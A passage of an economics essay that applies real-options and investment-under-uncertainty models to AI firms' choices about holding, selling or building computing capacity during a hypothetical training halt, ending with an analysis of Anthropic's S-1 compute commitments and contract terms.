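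The expected length of a halt is a poor guide to whether to hold. If there is any chance that the halt is permanent, its expected length is infinite, yet the firm that is 90 per cent sure it is temporary should still hold. The problem remains if "permanent" means thirty years. The expected length is then 3.9 years, far above the 1.6-year limit, because the small chance of a very long halt raises the average so much. A finance officer should instead ask how likely the halt is to end in the next few months, and ask again a few months later.

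Expecting a quick end can also make a firm sell sooner. Suppose a temporary halt would last only three months on average (L = 4). A year without resumption would then be strong evidence that the halt was permanent. The firm should sell after about one year, compared with 1.7 years when L is 1.

The same mathematics appears in a standard model of experimentation, the exponential bandit, named after the slot machine. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses a version in which each player divides time between a safe activity with a known income and a risky one, which pays out at random times if it is good and never if it is worthless. As long as no payout arrives, the players' belief that the risky activity is good falls at the same rate as the firm's belief that the halt is temporary. Once their belief falls below a cut-off, they switch permanently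 to the safe activity. One of the paper's examples is a group of oil companies exploring a new site that may be rich or barren.

The cut-off can be very low. Suppose the safe activity pays 1 a year, a good risky one pays 2 on average in yearly lumps, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A player who cared only about immediate income would stop when their belief that the risky activity is good fell to 50 per cent. A single player following the best plan would continue until it fell to about 8 per cent, because one success would reveal an activity worth pursuing for ever. The AI firm in the example gives up at 62.5 per cent because its prize is smaller relative to the cost of waiting.

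An oil company learns about a site only if somebody drills, but a firm in a halt learns about the halt's likely length from the calendar and the news, even if it has sold its chips. If it finds out that selling was a mistake, it must pay the full cost of getting back in.

Drilling also encourages free-riding, since each company would prefer to watch the others spend the money. With the same figures, Keller and colleagues' formulas imply that five cooperating players should continue until their belief falls to about 2 per cent. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they stop at 8 per cent, as a single player would. Firms that only wait for a halt to end do not face this problem. They might face it if convincing safety research would end the halt sooner, since every firm would benefit from work that one firm had paid for.

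The government can change how firms interpret the lack of news. Suppose it orders a study to decide whether the halt will end, with a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result, and promises to publish the result either way. If favourable and unfavourable results take equally long, a firm that has waited a year without a result still puts the chance of a favourable one at 90 per cent, so it has no reason to sell until the study appears. With results arriving at a rate of 1 a year, holding is worth about 116 instead of 111. If the government announces only good news, firms become less confident that the halt will end the longer they hear nothing, and they eventually sell.

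### Policy changes with a cause

Unlike the halt in this model, a real halt would not end by pure chance. Economists who study uncertain taxes and economic reforms have faced the same problem, and their results depend on how they model the uncertainty. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared taxes that drift continuously, like the prices in the standard models, with taxes that jump at random moments. When taxes jumped, the prospect of a switch reduced the gain from delaying an investment, and more uncertainty could make firms invest sooner. The political risk of a halt therefore may not make firms wait longer, as extra price volatility would in the standard models.

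A halt may also return after it ends. *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) studies a similar risk, that a government will reverse an economic reform after firms have invested in response. In Rodrik's model, the value of investing has the same form as the value of holding chips. It is the yearly return plus the chance of reversal times the value left after a reversal, all divided by the sum of the discount rate and the chance of reversal. The risk discourages investment because moving capital in and out is costly. If those costs add up to three-quarters of the capital's price, a 10 per cent yearly chance of reversal discourages investment as much as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return.

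In the chip example, the risk of another halt reduces V. Suppose the original V of 180 comes from training profits that start at 72 a year and shrink as the chips age. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a new halt, and the firm would then sell its chips at their resale value, V falls to about 153. The firm should then hold only if it expects the current halt to last less than 1.1 years.

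Governments usually change policy in response to circumstances. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Policy Change* (Pawlina and Kort, 2001) models a firm whose cost of investing jumps when economic conditions reach a certain level, for instance because the government cuts a tax credit. The firm can observe the conditions but has only a rough idea of the level that will trigger the change. A little uncertainty about that level makes the firm willing to invest at a lower project value, while a lot makes it require a higher one. The model ties the chance of a policy change to conditions firms can observe, unlike models that assume a constant chance.

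A halt with published conditions for lifting it would be closer to this approach than to a constant L. Suppose lifting it requires two milestones, such as agreement on a safety test and then a model that passes it, and each takes 0.8 years on average. The halt then lasts 1.6 years on average, the length at which a firm facing a constant L would be indifferent between holding and selling. But with two milestones, holding is worth only 93 at the start for every 100 of resale value, because the halt is very unlikely to end in the first few weeks, so the firm should sell. After the first milestone, holding is worth 130 for every 100 of resale value, and a firm that still has its chips should keep them. A firm that sells on the first day may therefore want its chips back before the halt ends, at the same time as its rivals want theirs.

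### How legal terms change the decision

The legal terms of a halt enter the model through the same few quantities. The table changes one part of the example at a time from a baseline with a holding cost of 10 and a 1.6-year limit.

| Change to the example | Longest expected halt for which holding pays |
|---|---|
| Permitted work earns a net 15 a year | 3.2 years |
| Government pays the holding cost | 2.0 years |
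| Fewer permitted buyers, so resale value is 60 | 3.5 years |
| Government bans all sales | 18 years |
| Permitted work is restricted for everyone, so resale value is 50 | 4.3 years |

A longer limit does not mean the firm is better off. If L is 0.4, the firm would like to sell its chips for 100. Under a sales ban it cannot, so it holds them even though they are worth only 77.5 to it, and it keeps paying for upkeep because the only alternative is to abandon them.

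Announcing a sales ban in advance can lead firms to sell before it takes effect. In the version with a possibly permanent halt, a firm whose belief lies between 62.5 and about 85 per cent holds only because it can sell later. If the government announced that sales would become illegal next month, that firm should sell this month. To keep chips where they were, a government would have to impose the ban without warning.

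If a ban on redeployment applies to one firm and the resale price stays at 100, the longest expected halt for which the firm should hold its chips falls from 3.2 years to 1.6. If the ban applies to everyone, buyers lose their main use for the chips too. At a resale price of 50, the firm would gain so little by selling that it should hold for an expected halt of up to 4.3 years.

Fixed review dates concentrate the firm's decisions around a few days. Suppose the halt can end only at a review, and the next one has an even chance of ending it. With a holding cost of 10, the firm should hold only if the review is less than about eight months away. If permitted work earns 15, that limit rises to about fifteen months. In both cases, the firm should sell right after an unfavourable review if the next one is years away.

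With these figures, if reviews came every three years, as in MIRI's draft treaty, a firm should sell on the first day even if it was certain that the first review would end the halt. But changes would not have to wait for a review, because Scher and colleagues' draft lets an executive council amend the treaty at any time if all members agree. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could block a change.

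The draft also lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, but a country that left would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A firm there would get no resumption value from its chips and could at best sell them during the notice period. The firm should therefore not treat withdrawal as another way for the halt to end, and should leave the chance of it out of L.

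Compensation affects the choice only if it depends on what the firm does. A lump sum paid to every owner on the first day leaves the rule unchanged, although it may help a firm that is short of cash. A yearly payment for keeping chips reduces c. To persuade a firm that expects a four-year halt to hold, the government would have to pay it 30 a year for every 100 of resale value, enough to cover upkeep and leave 20 a year towards interest and ageing.

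The government could also buy the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the United States could bring chips into monitored sites through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. If it took the chips at the market price of 100, a firm that expected a one-year halt would lose 21, because holding them would be worth 121 to that firm. Voluntary sellers would ask for at least 121, and the firms most confident of an early end would ask for more.

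### When debt decides

The rule assumes that the firm can afford to wait. Suppose it owes 80 on its chips, and the lender can demand repayment once their resale value falls below the debt. If the chips lose 30 per cent a year, they reach that point in about nine months. With L = 1, the halt has a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long. The lender may then force a sale, even though the chips are still worth 21 per cent more to the firm than their market price.

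The lender may be acting sensibly, since it would get none of the profit from an early restart but would lose money if the chips kept falling in value. A new lender or investor who shared the firm's view of L could pay off the loan and keep the chips in place. But one may be hard to find during a halt, because anyone who lends to AI companies would probably have other bad loans.

Debt can also make a firm hold for too long. Suppose it owes 90 at 10 per cent interest, L is 0.5, and the owners can walk away and leave the chips to the lender. Holding until the end of the halt is worth only 89 in total, so the firm as a whole would do better to sell for 100. But a sale leaves the owners with 10 after they repay the loan, while holding for up to 1.3 years and then walking away is worth about 13 to them, because the lender bears most of the loss if the halt continues. Two firms with the same chips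 and the same view of the halt may therefore act differently if they borrowed differently.

### The government's own option

The government decides when the halt ends, and it has its own reasons to wait. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators have a real option too. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Companies experience this option as regulatory uncertainty.

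Rinehart uses the argument to oppose passing AI laws too early. It assumes that the government can still act effectively later, which supporters of a halt doubt. Once a halt is in force, the same reasoning can favour keeping it, because a government can reimpose a halt after lifting it too soon but cannot undo the harm from a dangerous model trained in the meantime.

Suppose that ending the halt today has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 500. Ending it is worth 40 on average, so a government that could never learn more should do so. But if research will eventually show which case is true, the government can wait and end the halt only if doing so is safe. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, waiting is better if the average time to an answer is less than 12.5 years. The firm with a holding cost of 10 would sell if it expected to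 wait more than 1.6 years.

The large gap between those limits comes partly from the invented loss of 500. It also exists because the firm pays to keep ageing chips, while the government in the example pays nothing to wait and its prize does not shrink. If the government had to pay firms 5 a year to keep their capacity, its limit would fall from 12.5 years to about 5.6. Compensation could thus encourage firms to hold their capacity, both by reducing their costs and by giving the government a reason to decide sooner.

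Firms' choices may in turn affect the government. Rodrik gives several reasons why a reform is more likely to survive if firms invest in response to it. Investors lobby to keep the reform, for instance, and a growing economy brings in more tax. A reform may therefore fail merely because firms expected it to fail and did not invest.

A halt could work the same way, with the same chips and the same law leading to either of two outcomes. Suppose L would be 0.8 if most AI firms kept their chips and researchers, because they would keep pressing for permission to use them, but only 0.4 if most had sold their chips and moved into other business. The firm in the example should hold only if L is at least 0.625. If it expects the others to hold, it should hold too, and the halt will last 1.25 years on average. If it expects them to sell, it should sell, and the average becomes 2.5 years.

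Holding could also delay the end of the halt, because a government that feared a sudden jump in AI progress might be slower to lift it if firms had large clusters ready to start. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that a country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty, which is partly why their draft allows caps on chip production. Suppose L falls evenly from 0.8 if no firm holds to 0.4 if all do. Each firm would then want to sell if all held, and would regret selling if all sold. If the firms are identical, about 44 per cent of them hold in equilibrium, because L is then 0.625 and holding and selling are equally good.

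## Why a firm might keep building during a halt

The hold-or-sell rule covers capacity that a firm already has. The firm must also decide whether to add more, such as a new data centre, while the main use of that capacity is illegal. The obvious answer is to wait. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that expects a tax change of unknown size. The firm stops investing for a while, then carries out its shelved projects once it knows the outcome.

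Waiting is right for anything a firm can buy and switch on at once. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, models a firm that may not sell its product until a ban ends. If the project takes no time to build, the firm should never invest during the ban, because investing early would bring forward the expense but no revenue. The case for waiting assumes that the new capacity has no permitted use during the halt. If a data centre could cover its costs by running existing models, the usual building trigger applies.

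A firm might keep building during a halt if construction is slow, if building teaches it something it could not learn by waiting, or if a rival might restart first.

### Construction takes time

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to expand computing power at different scales. The table adds gas turbines, which many new data centres need for electricity. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that turbine lead times have reached five to seven years.

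| What the firm needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new gas turbine | 5–7 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Build times vary a lot between projects. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion site will probably take four to five years.

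Suppose a halt bans training but not building, and a data centre takes three years to complete. In this invented example, the firm pays $3 million at the start for permits and a grid connection, which take a year and a half to get. It then spends $27 million on construction and, half a year before opening, orders $70 million of chips. The finished cluster is worth $200 million on the day it can start training, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

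Without a halt, the project is worth $67.4 million today. A halt that will last exactly two years does not change that value, because the site could not open before the third year anyway. Jeon calls this harmless regulation. If the firm waited for the halt to end before starting to build, it would needlessly reduce the project's value to $55.2 million.

Now suppose the halt ends at random, after two years on average. If the firm builds on the normal schedule, there is a 22 per cent chance that the halt will outlast construction and leave a finished cluster idle. Even with that risk, building on the normal schedule makes the project worth $61.9 million, compared with $56.2 million if the firm waits for the halt to end. Building the site now but ordering the chips only when training is legal raises the value slightly, to $62.9 million. The difference between the two building plans would be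 larger if the example counted how fast idle chips lose value.

Building early pays only if the cluster is worth much more than it costs. Without a halt, the project is worthwhile if the finished cluster will be worth more than about $109 million. With the random halt, building the site early is better than waiting only if that value exceeds about $123 million. Jeon finds the same pattern when the construction time and the length of the ban are uncertain. A firm needs higher demand to invest during the ban than after it, and the difference is largest for quick projects and long bans.

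The example also fixes the cluster's value in advance. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about what a firm should do when it can't predict that value and construction is slow.

Majd and Pindyck (1985) found in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* that slow construction makes uncertainty a stronger reason to delay. In their model, a firm builds in stages, spends at most $1 million a year, and can pause and resume at no cost. At 20 per cent volatility, the firm should start a $6 million project only if it is worth at least $11.02 million, although the planned spending has a present value of $5.65 million. If the firm could build instantly, the threshold would be $8.6 million. At 40 per cent volatility, the threshold for the slow project rises to $24.53 million.

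The finished project needs to be worth less to justify continuing as the work advances. Once the firm has spent half the money, it should continue as long as the finished project would be worth at least $5.21 million. A halt could therefore stop firms from starting new sites while they carry on with half-built ones.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that uncertainty can instead lead a firm to invest sooner if the project takes a long time and the firm can abandon it. In an invented example, a plant costs 20 to start and 80 to finish a year later, and earns its first yearly profit a year after that. In one year the firm will learn whether the profit will be 30 or 5 a year, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, starting now is worth 80.0 and waiting for the news 81.8. If the possible profits are 40 and −5, the average is the same, but starting now is worth 125.5 and waiting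 123.1.

After bad news, the firm abandons the plant in both cases and has lost only the first 20. After good news, a firm that waited earns its profits a year late, and this delay costs more when the good profit is higher. The size of the good outcome therefore affects the decision, so the bad news principle does not hold here.

Majd and Pindyck take the value of the finished project as given, including any right to shut it down, and then make that value more volatile. Bar-Ilan and Strange make prices more volatile instead. In their model the firm can avoid the worst outcomes by abandoning the project, so more volatile prices raise the average payoff and make delay more expensive.

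Later work suggests that the second effect appears only when construction takes a very long time. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility that has to meet unpredictable demand. If a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the utility wait longer and then build a bigger plant. If it takes eight years, uncertainty matters much less, and can make the utility build a slightly smaller plant slightly sooner. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworks the 1996 model and finds that with short lags, uncertainty always discourages investment. With long lags, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point, then discourages it.

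A data centre that takes one to three years to build is closer to the utility's one-year plant than to its eight-year one, so volatile demand is a weak reason to build data centres during a halt. It might be a better reason to build chip factories and power plants. Chips arrive too quickly for this argument to apply, but they are easy to resell, which may also matter. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags and greater uncertainty need not raise the investment trigger if the firm can recover enough of its money or the project's value grows fast enough.

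### What a firm can learn only by building

In the models so far, news arrives whether or not the firm invests. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) distinguishes this outside uncertainty from technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work.

One of his examples is a project that pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of finishing is therefore $3, so a firm that commits to finishing loses $0.20 on average. If the firm instead pays for the first phase and gives up if a second is needed, the project is worth −1 + ½ × 2.8 = $0.40.

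In his other example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 now, but next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal odds. Investing now earns $0.20. If the interest rate is zero, waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns an average of ½ × ($3.20 − $2) = $0.60. Both projects have uncertain costs, but the firm should start the first at once and delay the second.

Pindyck turns this into a limit on the expected cost at which a firm should proceed. Outside uncertainty lowers the limit and technical uncertainty raises it. With technical uncertainty only and no discounting, the limit is

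(1 + s²/2)V,

where V is the value of the finished project and s measures how much the estimated cost jumps about as the work proceeds. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, s is about 0.63. The firm should then start even if it expects to spend 20 per cent more than the project is worth, because it can stop if the early work goes badly.

Outside uncertainty has a much stronger effect when both are present. For example, suppose a project is worth $10 million, the firm can spend at most $2 million a year on it, and interest is 5 per cent.

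| Uncertainty about cost | Highest expected cost at which to proceed, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 8.93 |
| Technical only (s = 0.6) | 10.69 |
| Outside only (20% a year) | 4.95 |
| Both | 5.90 |

Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and was expected to cost $1,435 on average. Without outside uncertainty, the limit was between $1,550 and $1,881, so the average plant was worth building. But Pindyck attributes most of the outside uncertainty to regulators, who kept changing the rules. If this uncertainty made costs vary by 20 per cent a year, the limit fell below $900, and utilities would have been right to stop work on plants that were 40 per cent complete. He assumes that utilities could stop and resume at no cost, so he probably overstates the case for stopping.

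AI research involves a lot of technical uncertainty, since nobody knows whether a new training method works at scale until somebody tries it. If such uncertainty encourages firms to keep doing research in uncertain times, research spending should fall less than other investment in recessions. Crouzet and Eberly's *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* reports preliminary evidence of this pattern. In quarterly data for the American private sector since 1950, the ups and downs of output have a correlation of 0.73 with those of investment in equipment and buildings, but only 0.45 with those of investment in research and development. Research spending rose as a share of output in some recessions, including those of 2008 and 2020.

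These figures do not prove that learning is the cause. Crouzet and Eberly cite earlier work that attributes the steadiness of research to the cost of adjusting it or to changes in what else a firm could do with the resources. Most of the variation in their data happens within firms, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from some firms taking over research that others drop.

A halt would remove much of this reason to invest. If training a better model is illegal, the firm can't find out whether the model would have worked by building a new cluster. A halt would also add outside uncertainty about when training can resume, which favours waiting because the firm can learn about the date without building anything.

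The firm could still learn from permitted work. It might build a small hall to test a new cooling system, or try ways to run existing models more cheaply. In Tewari's model of AI adoption, a small trial is better than waiting if the skills it builds are worth more than the trial costs. That could justify a test hall during a halt, but hardly a cluster of 100,000 chips.

### The fear of restarting second

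An AI company that waits might lose its opportunity to rivals, whereas the models of waiting usually describe a firm whose opportunity will still be there next year. Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 how much such competition can matter, using a model of a market in which several identical firms add capacity as demand grows.

In a simple version of his model with n firms, each firm adds capacity when the value of that capacity exceeds its cost by 1/(ne − 1) times the cost, where e is the percentage by which sales fall if the price rises by 1 per cent. If e is 1.5, a single firm waits until new capacity is worth three times its cost. With two firms, each builds when the capacity is worth 50 per cent more than its cost, and with ten firms, only 7 per cent more. If a firm waits for a larger margin, the others build first and push the price down.

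Competition can slow firms down. Jeon's survey of earlier research includes a winner-takes-all contest in which rivals may delay, despite the danger of losing, because they are unsure when a discovery will come. It also describes a market in which a weaker firm with a longer construction time becomes the leader by starting earlier. An AI company with a slow grid connection might do the same during a halt.

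A halt that binds every firm weakens the fear of rivals, because no firm can use a lead in training capacity until the halt ends. In this invented example, two firms each have a site that is complete except for its chips. Filling the site with chips costs a firm 40 a year in interest and ageing. If the halt ends when only one firm is ready, that firm gains 60 and the other loses 60. If both or neither are ready, neither firm gains.

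With a resumption rate of 0.3 a year, being ready is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 a year to each firm. Chips cost 40 a year, so neither firm buys them. If the rate rises to 1, being ready is worth 60 a year and both firms buy. Their advantages then cancel out, so each pays 40 a year and gains nothing. Both would be better off if neither bought, but a firm that held back alone would risk losing 60. The race starts once the resumption rate passes two-thirds, which means the expected wait is less than 1.5 years.

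In practice, a firm would probably start earlier, because chips take about half a year to arrive and buildings take longer. If lifting the halt requires two milestones, firms might begin ordering as soon as they expect the first. A firm would also still fear its rivals during a halt that bound it alone, or one that left out a country with strong AI companies.

Firms may misread each other during a halt. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive with a delay. The players alternate between periods of shrinking investment and periods of none. Without the delay, they would invest steadily and, if no result came, eventually stop for good. If halted firms behave similarly, a pause in a rival's construction is poor evidence that the rival has given up.

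A large owner of capacity also has a reason not to build. Crosier and colleagues point out that each new power plant lowers the price its owner earns on existing plants, so investment can stop even while demand is growing. The July 2026 capacity auction of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia, attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply for 2028–29, although PJM had raised its demand forecast for that year by roughly 2,000 megawatts. During a halt, a company that earns money by running existing models would similarly push down its own prices by opening another data centre. A smaller company with little existing income to lose might build instead.

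### Land, permits and places in the queue

A firm that fears restarting late can buy land, apply for permits, join the queue for a grid connection and pay deposits on equipment without building a whole cluster. These steps are often slow but cheap, and Epoch AI notes that permitting can start before a project has its funding. Federal environmental reviews in the United States averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, so a firm that completed one during a halt could restart years earlier than one that had not.

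In the three-year example, the firm could spend $3 million on the permits and grid connection now, then start construction only when the halt ends. The table compares this with the other plans for halts of different expected lengths. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Two-year halt | Five-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until the halt ends | 56.2 | 44.9 | 33.7 |
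| Get permits and grid connection only | 61.9 | 50.0 | 37.1 |
| Build the site, order chips when the halt ends | 62.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| Build and fill the site on the normal schedule | 61.9 | 40.3 | 12.5 |

With a two-year halt, the $3 million step gives the firm about five-sixths of what it can gain by building the site early. With a five- or ten-year halt, it is the best of the four plans. This seriously weakens the argument that slow construction should make firms keep building, because much of the delay comes from paperwork and queues, which a firm can deal with before starting construction.

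The result depends on the permits and the grid place staying valid. A yearly fee paid until the halt ended would cancel the advantage over doing nothing if it reached about $3.4 million in the two-year case, or $0.7 million in the ten-year case. A grid operator might also take back an unused place, particularly if other customers needed the power. If a government froze data-centre building too, as members of the US Senate have proposed and some states have considered, the permit might be worthless when the halt on training ended.

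Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2025), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity’s Long and Variable Lags*, found that ordinary commercial projects also spend a long and highly variable time in planning. In their model, construction responds less to good news when few projects are in planning. A halt during which firms stopped planning as well as building could therefore delay new capacity by more than the time construction takes.

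A deposit can replace chips in the same way. In the hold-or-sell example, a firm with a resumption rate of 1 kept chips that it could have sold for 100, because replacements would cost 120 and arrive too late. If a supplier promised to deliver replacements on the day the halt ended, the firm should sell its chips and pay for the promise, as long as the fee was less than about 30 a year.

A supplier might not be able to keep a promise to deliver chips when the halt ends, because every customer would claim them on the same day. It would need a stock of chips or spare factory capacity, and either would cost money throughout the halt. A deposit that only reserves a place in the queue is cheaper, but its value depends on how many firms are ahead and how fast the factory can work. Land and permits have a similar weakness if every firm has them, because the firms would then compete for the same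 builders, turbines and chips. A firm that had finished building during the halt would need only the chips.

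## What company filings and chip prices show

Most of the figures so far were invented. Real ones became available in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had amended it three times by 17 November. It is now fairly clear what the company has promised to pay for computing, but much less clear which of those payments it could stop if training became illegal.

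### What a halt would idle

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 55 per cent of its revenue. Most of the money went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, as Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

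In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be about 27 per cent of the computing bill. He also puts the cost of computing for research at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole computing bill, so it must include other research costs, such as salaries.

Research therefore takes up roughly 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing. A halt would idle a smaller share, because research includes small experiments, safety tests and attempts to run existing models more cheaply, much of which might stay legal. The split does not show how much computing goes into the large training runs that a halt would ban.

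Finding other work for the chips should be easy at first. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. If Anthropic moved all its research computing to customers, it would have about 3.7 times as much computing to sell. Prices could then fall by almost three-quarters before its revenue dropped below the present level, as long as customers bought everything on offer. They might not, since other AI companies would be making the same switch.

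### What the totals count

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each report included.

The easiest total to break down is the $518 billion in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a September draft of the filing. It covers six partners: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), chip leases arranged through Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX (up to $84.5 billion), and AMD (about $20 billion). Anthropic wrote that about 80 per cent of this was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four items add up to about that share.

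*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of signed contracts to an estimate for extra Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub gives only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started for that date, so most of the contracts were probably signed later. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an investor's figure of $637 billion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give the highest October counts, at about $800 billion.

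Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in AI commitments on 2 November, covering purchases and leases that run as late as 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Total, in billions of dollars | What it counts |
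|---|---|
| 475 (Kahn) | Cloud computing only, including the whole SpaceX deal, which either side can end early |
| 518 (KSL) | Six partners, from the September draft |
| 542–567 (Forlini) | $417 billion of contracts plus $125–150 billion of chips for 2028–31 |
| 637 (Fried) | No breakdown, but close to Kahn's 475 plus the Broadcom leases |
| Up to 750 (Kahn) | Cloud computing plus leased chips, and apparently some later capacity |
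| About 800 (Parekh) | A count by partner, including cloud contracts and the Broadcom leases |
| 900.9 (EconoTimes) | All purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing |

Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, but it is incomplete and is not a debt due today. It leaves out $150–175 billion of likely payments whose size depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. However, $213.8 billion of the 2 November total came from contracts that someone has a right to terminate or that still have conditions to meet. For example, some suppliers have yet to find the money or the buildings. Lenders might refuse to finance a new AI data centre during a halt, and some of these contracts would then lapse without Anthropic doing anything.

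### A bill that keeps growing

Anthropic signed these contracts to expand, so its payments would rise during a halt even if its business did not grow. Its computing cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average $117 billion a year, three times the present rate.

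If a halt had begun on 1 October 2026 and frozen Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, the payments would exceed revenue by about $3 billion in the first year and $49 billion in each later one. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion, which would run out in the first half of 2030. It would run out sooner after counting salaries and other costs, and later if the company sold shares or if contracts that depend on unmet conditions lapsed.

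So Anthropic could probably afford to keep its capacity through a halt of a year or two, but a four-year halt would force it to renegotiate, regardless of the hold-or-sell rule's result.

Some of its promised funding might also be unavailable. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A company that stopped expanding because of a halt could miss both the revenue targets and the capacity milestones.

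Anthropic does plan for weak demand. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better nine times out of ten. But a company can prepare for weak demand and still have no plan for a law that stops it from using most of its computers as intended.

### Who can walk away

Many computing contracts contain real options, though the company paying for the capacity doesn't always hold them.

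| Contract | Who can end it or pass it on | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic, if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | Otherwise at least $276.2 billion in minimum payments |
| Anthropic's deal with SpaceX | Either side, after a first period ending in January or March 2027 | 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's chip leases through Broadcom | Nobody, unless one side defaults | Five years of rent |
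| Meta's lease on its Hyperion data centre | Meta, at the end of each term | Possibly a payment if the site has lost value |
| CoreWeave's deal with Nvidia | CoreWeave can pass unsold capacity to Nvidia | Nothing further for CoreWeave |

Anthropic has almost no way to get out of its three cloud contracts. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Its one useful right is to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year.

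Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so using it costs almost nothing extra. During a halt, it should accept almost any permitted work, even at very low prices. Those prices would hurt a rival that owned its chips but still had to pay for electricity.

Anthropic and SpaceX each hold an option to end their deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus records this term and payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The companies have since expanded the deal. Fried reports that the payments will reach $3.1 billion a month and could total $120.5 billion by 2029.

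If a halt began after the first period had ended, Anthropic could end the SpaceX contract for about $9.3 billion, the price of three more months at the full rate, which makes this capacity the first to drop. But SpaceX could also give notice when a halt ended and computing became scarce, then use the chips for its own models or rent them to somebody who paid more. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX told its investors it would do both kinds of business.

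Anthropic could therefore pay SpaceX throughout a halt and then lose the chips three months after the halt ends, so they have a much lower resumption value than chips Anthropic owns.

Short-term computing commitments, which let a company give up capacity sooner, seem to be expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on them in the third quarter, about half its computing bill. This capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the extra cost pays for flexibility, but much of it probably reflects a shortage, since Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved. The filing does not separate the two.

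### Leases that shift the risk

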